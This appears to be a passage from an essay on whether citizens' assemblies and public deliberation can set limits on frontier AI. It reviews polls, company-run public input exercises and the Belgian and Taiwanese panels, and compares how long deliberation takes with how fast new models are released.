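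Pew also found that only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. In a global assembly like Landemore's, with seats allocated by population, many members would start out knowing little about AI. They would need more time to learn, and whoever taught them would have more influence over them.

### What organised deliberation has produced

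The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland goes a little further than an ordinary poll by showing people arguments on both sides before they answer. It surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. Respondents found the argument that regulation may harm innovation fairly convincing, but bipartisan majorities still favoured all five proposals it tested for domestic AI rules. Support for regulation therefore doesn't depend on people being unaware of the case against it. But respondents answered alone and couldn't question experts.

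**Anthropic's public constitution.** In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to guide technology, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. A survey company recruited them to resemble the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, roughly 35 each.

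Most statements drew wide agreement, and the resulting principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. A small model that Anthropic trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on the company's, with similar ability. Participants didn't talk to one another and voted only once, so the exercise couldn't show whether discussion would change their minds. Anthropic had no duty to use the result in a product.

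In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each. One team, led by Andrew Konya, held online discussions with more than 1,500 members of the American public and used software for finding points on which different groups agree. The team wrote guidelines for how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final texts, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group the team checked, including supporters of both parties. One run of the process took two weeks and cost around $10,000.

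OpenAI published the lessons of the programme in January 2024 and set up a team for what it called collective alignment. In August 2025 that team reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people from several countries judged answers from AI models. The team compared their judgments with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the rules. Where they didn't, OpenAI alone decided which rules to change, and it changed only some of them.

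In a deliberative poll, a sample of the population answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, talks in small groups, puts questions to experts and then answers the questionnaire again. The change in their answers is an estimate of how information and discussion change opinion. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one with Meta in October 2023, asking 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should advise people and interact with them.

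Participants became somewhat more positive about AI, and majorities accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know what they are talking to. This is mild evidence against the assumption, sometimes made by campaigners, that a better-informed public would want stricter limits. However, the participants were discussing how chatbots should behave and never considered an AI that might escape control. Meta did not promise to follow the participants' advice. Stanford has since organised a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere and Microsoft, which at least makes it harder for one firm to shape the agenda.

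In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government convened 60 residents chosen by lot. They met over three weekends between February and April and recommended what Europe should do about AI. The panel was advisory, and the EU had already agreed on the text of its main AI law, the AI Act, so the panel could influence only later policy.

Taiwan's panel had a more visible effect. In March 2024 the digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers. It picked about 450 volunteers who mirrored the population. They spent a day in online groups of around ten, discussing what to do about false and fraudulent content, including scam advertisements made with AI. They strongly supported making platforms verify who pays for an advertisement. The ministry already wanted to act, and nobody was obliged to follow the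 panel, but in July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to do this.

### Can lay people judge a technical limit?

The participants in these exercises wrote rules for how chatbots should behave or recommended public policy. None of them tried to set a technical threshold, such as how much computing power a training run may use or which test score should stop a model. There is decent evidence that ordinary people can write good rules for chatbots, but their ability to choose a technical threshold remains untested.

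Polls give some reason to doubt that the public can decide well. When Verasight asked people in June whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether one of the company's models was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Familiarity with AI products may not help much. Katherine Ognyanova, whose team surveyed 5,154 adults for Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), concluded that using AI seems to raise people's confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge".

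Pollsters don't know much about the public's technical views because they mostly avoid asking about them. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that her team asks the public only about broad attitudes and wouldn't use a term like "algorithmic bias". Even so, around a fifth of people say they aren't sure on some questions about AI.

The public seems to accept a large role for experts. In the Wisconsin report, Americans would give science 57% of the focus in policy debates about AI and the public's values 42%. An assembly could reflect that split by deciding how much risk is acceptable and leaving the measurements to scientists, as some supporters of assemblies propose.

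This division can fail even if lay people decide well. Suppose an assembly decides that no company may release a model with more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Somebody would then have to estimate the chance for a particular model, but Cotra warns that the methods for measuring loss of control aren't settled, so nobody could apply the limit.

A panel of citizens would probably do better with a question about uncertainty. Members could hear what evaluators know and don't know about a model, then decide what should happen when the evaluators can't tell whether it is dangerous. Similarly, jurors in a criminal trial rely on experts to carry out DNA tests, then decide whether the evidence leaves too much doubt.

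### Who chooses the question?

The most serious weakness of the public exercises so far is that the companies steered them by choosing the questions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each decided to build a product and then asked the public how it should behave. None asked whether to build the next one or how long to wait, the kind of omission DemocracyNext warned about.

Governments can leave out awkward questions too. Taiwan's ministry asked about a problem it wanted to solve, which helps explain why the law came so quickly. A US administration that wants to win the race with China could convene an honest, well-run assembly on labels for AI-generated images without ever letting it discuss how fast AI should be developed.

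Campaigners pay for polls too. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters commissioned for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former candidate for Congress and a prominent target of the AI industry. Voters in both parties wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI, a predictable result given those two options. But the poll also found that half of voters think AI is moving too fast, a lower share than AP-NORC found in the same month. AI also ranked last among 13 issues that voters cared about, which didn't help the sponsor's case.

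Poll sponsorship can't explain the main finding about pace, since pollsters with quite different sponsors have found it. But it could explain much of the support for a particular remedy, because the 40-point gap on data centers appeared when one pollster changed the wording of its question.

Members of an assembly can guard against a biased question or briefing better than poll respondents can, because they can ask for other experts, reject the question or add one of their own. Organisers could let companies, their critics and independent scientists each write part of the briefing, and publish all of it. A sponsor could also promise in advance to let members discuss whether development should continue. No company has made that promise about its own models, and whether OpenAI does so would be a good test of how serious it is about its call for democratic processes.

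Size matters as well, because chance can steer a small panel. Suppose 64% of a country wants a certain limit, and a lottery picks panel members who all agree to serve. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / n)

where n is the number of members. For 1,000 members it is about 3 points, so support on the panel would usually be between 61% and 67%. For 60 members, as in Belgium, it is about 12 points, and support could easily be anywhere from 52% to 76%. If the panel needs a two-thirds majority, the limit would pass roughly four times in ten, purely because of who was drawn. Matching members to the population by age, region and education reduces this somewhat. Discussion may also change their minds, which is the point of having it. Still, a panel of 60 is better suited to developing proposals than to casting a close and binding vote.

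### Four months in Taiwan, five months between models

At most five months separated Anthropic's releases of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.2. The public exercises took the following times:

| Process | Start and end | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Konya's guidelines for chatbots | One run | 2 weeks |
| Belgian citizens' panel | February to April 2024 | About 2 months |
| Taiwan's assembly and the law after it | March to July 2024 | About 4 months |
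| OpenAI's grant programme | May 2023 to January 2024 | Almost 8 months |
| Fable 5 to Mythos 5.2 | June to November 2026 | 5 months at most |

Deliberation is faster than its critics tend to assume. If a government had started a process like Taiwan's on the day Anthropic released Fable 5, it could have had a law in October, before METR published its November review of the models Anthropic had in July. Konya's method could have produced a public recommendation before the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable.

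The comparison is too favorable to the public, though, because the dates for Taiwan leave out the preparation before March, and the law dealt with fraud, which hardly anyone defends. A limit on frontier models would face opposition from companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and in the United States it might face a veto. Turning the recommendation into law would be the slow part, and it would take just as long if experts had written the recommendation.

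The Commerce Department acted within three days in June. No assembly can act that fast, so it would have to decide in advance what officials should do in an emergency. That works if the decision stays valid for several generations of models, which depends on how stable people's opinions are. Ipsos finds that attitudes to AI have barely moved since a jump after ChatGPT came out, even though the technology has changed enormously. But teams funded by OpenAI grants found that opinions on particular questions could change from one day to the next. A broad judgment about acceptable risk would probably last longer than an opinion on a specific rule.

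A standing assembly could save more time than a faster one. If members served for a year and met every month, they would already know the basics when a new model appeared. A government could replace a third of them every four months to keep companies from getting too friendly with them. They would still have missed the three days in June, but they could have reviewed the order before it ended 18 days later and told the Commerce Department whether the public thought the reason was good enough.

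Voters are also starting to care more about AI. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put it among the top five issues for the president and Congress. The share rose to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October, about level with crime and taxes, according to Navigator Research. Inflation was far ahead at 61%. Legislators can safely ignore an assembly's advice on a subject that few people vote on, so voters' growing concern may do more to get a recommendation into law than any improvement in how assemblies work.
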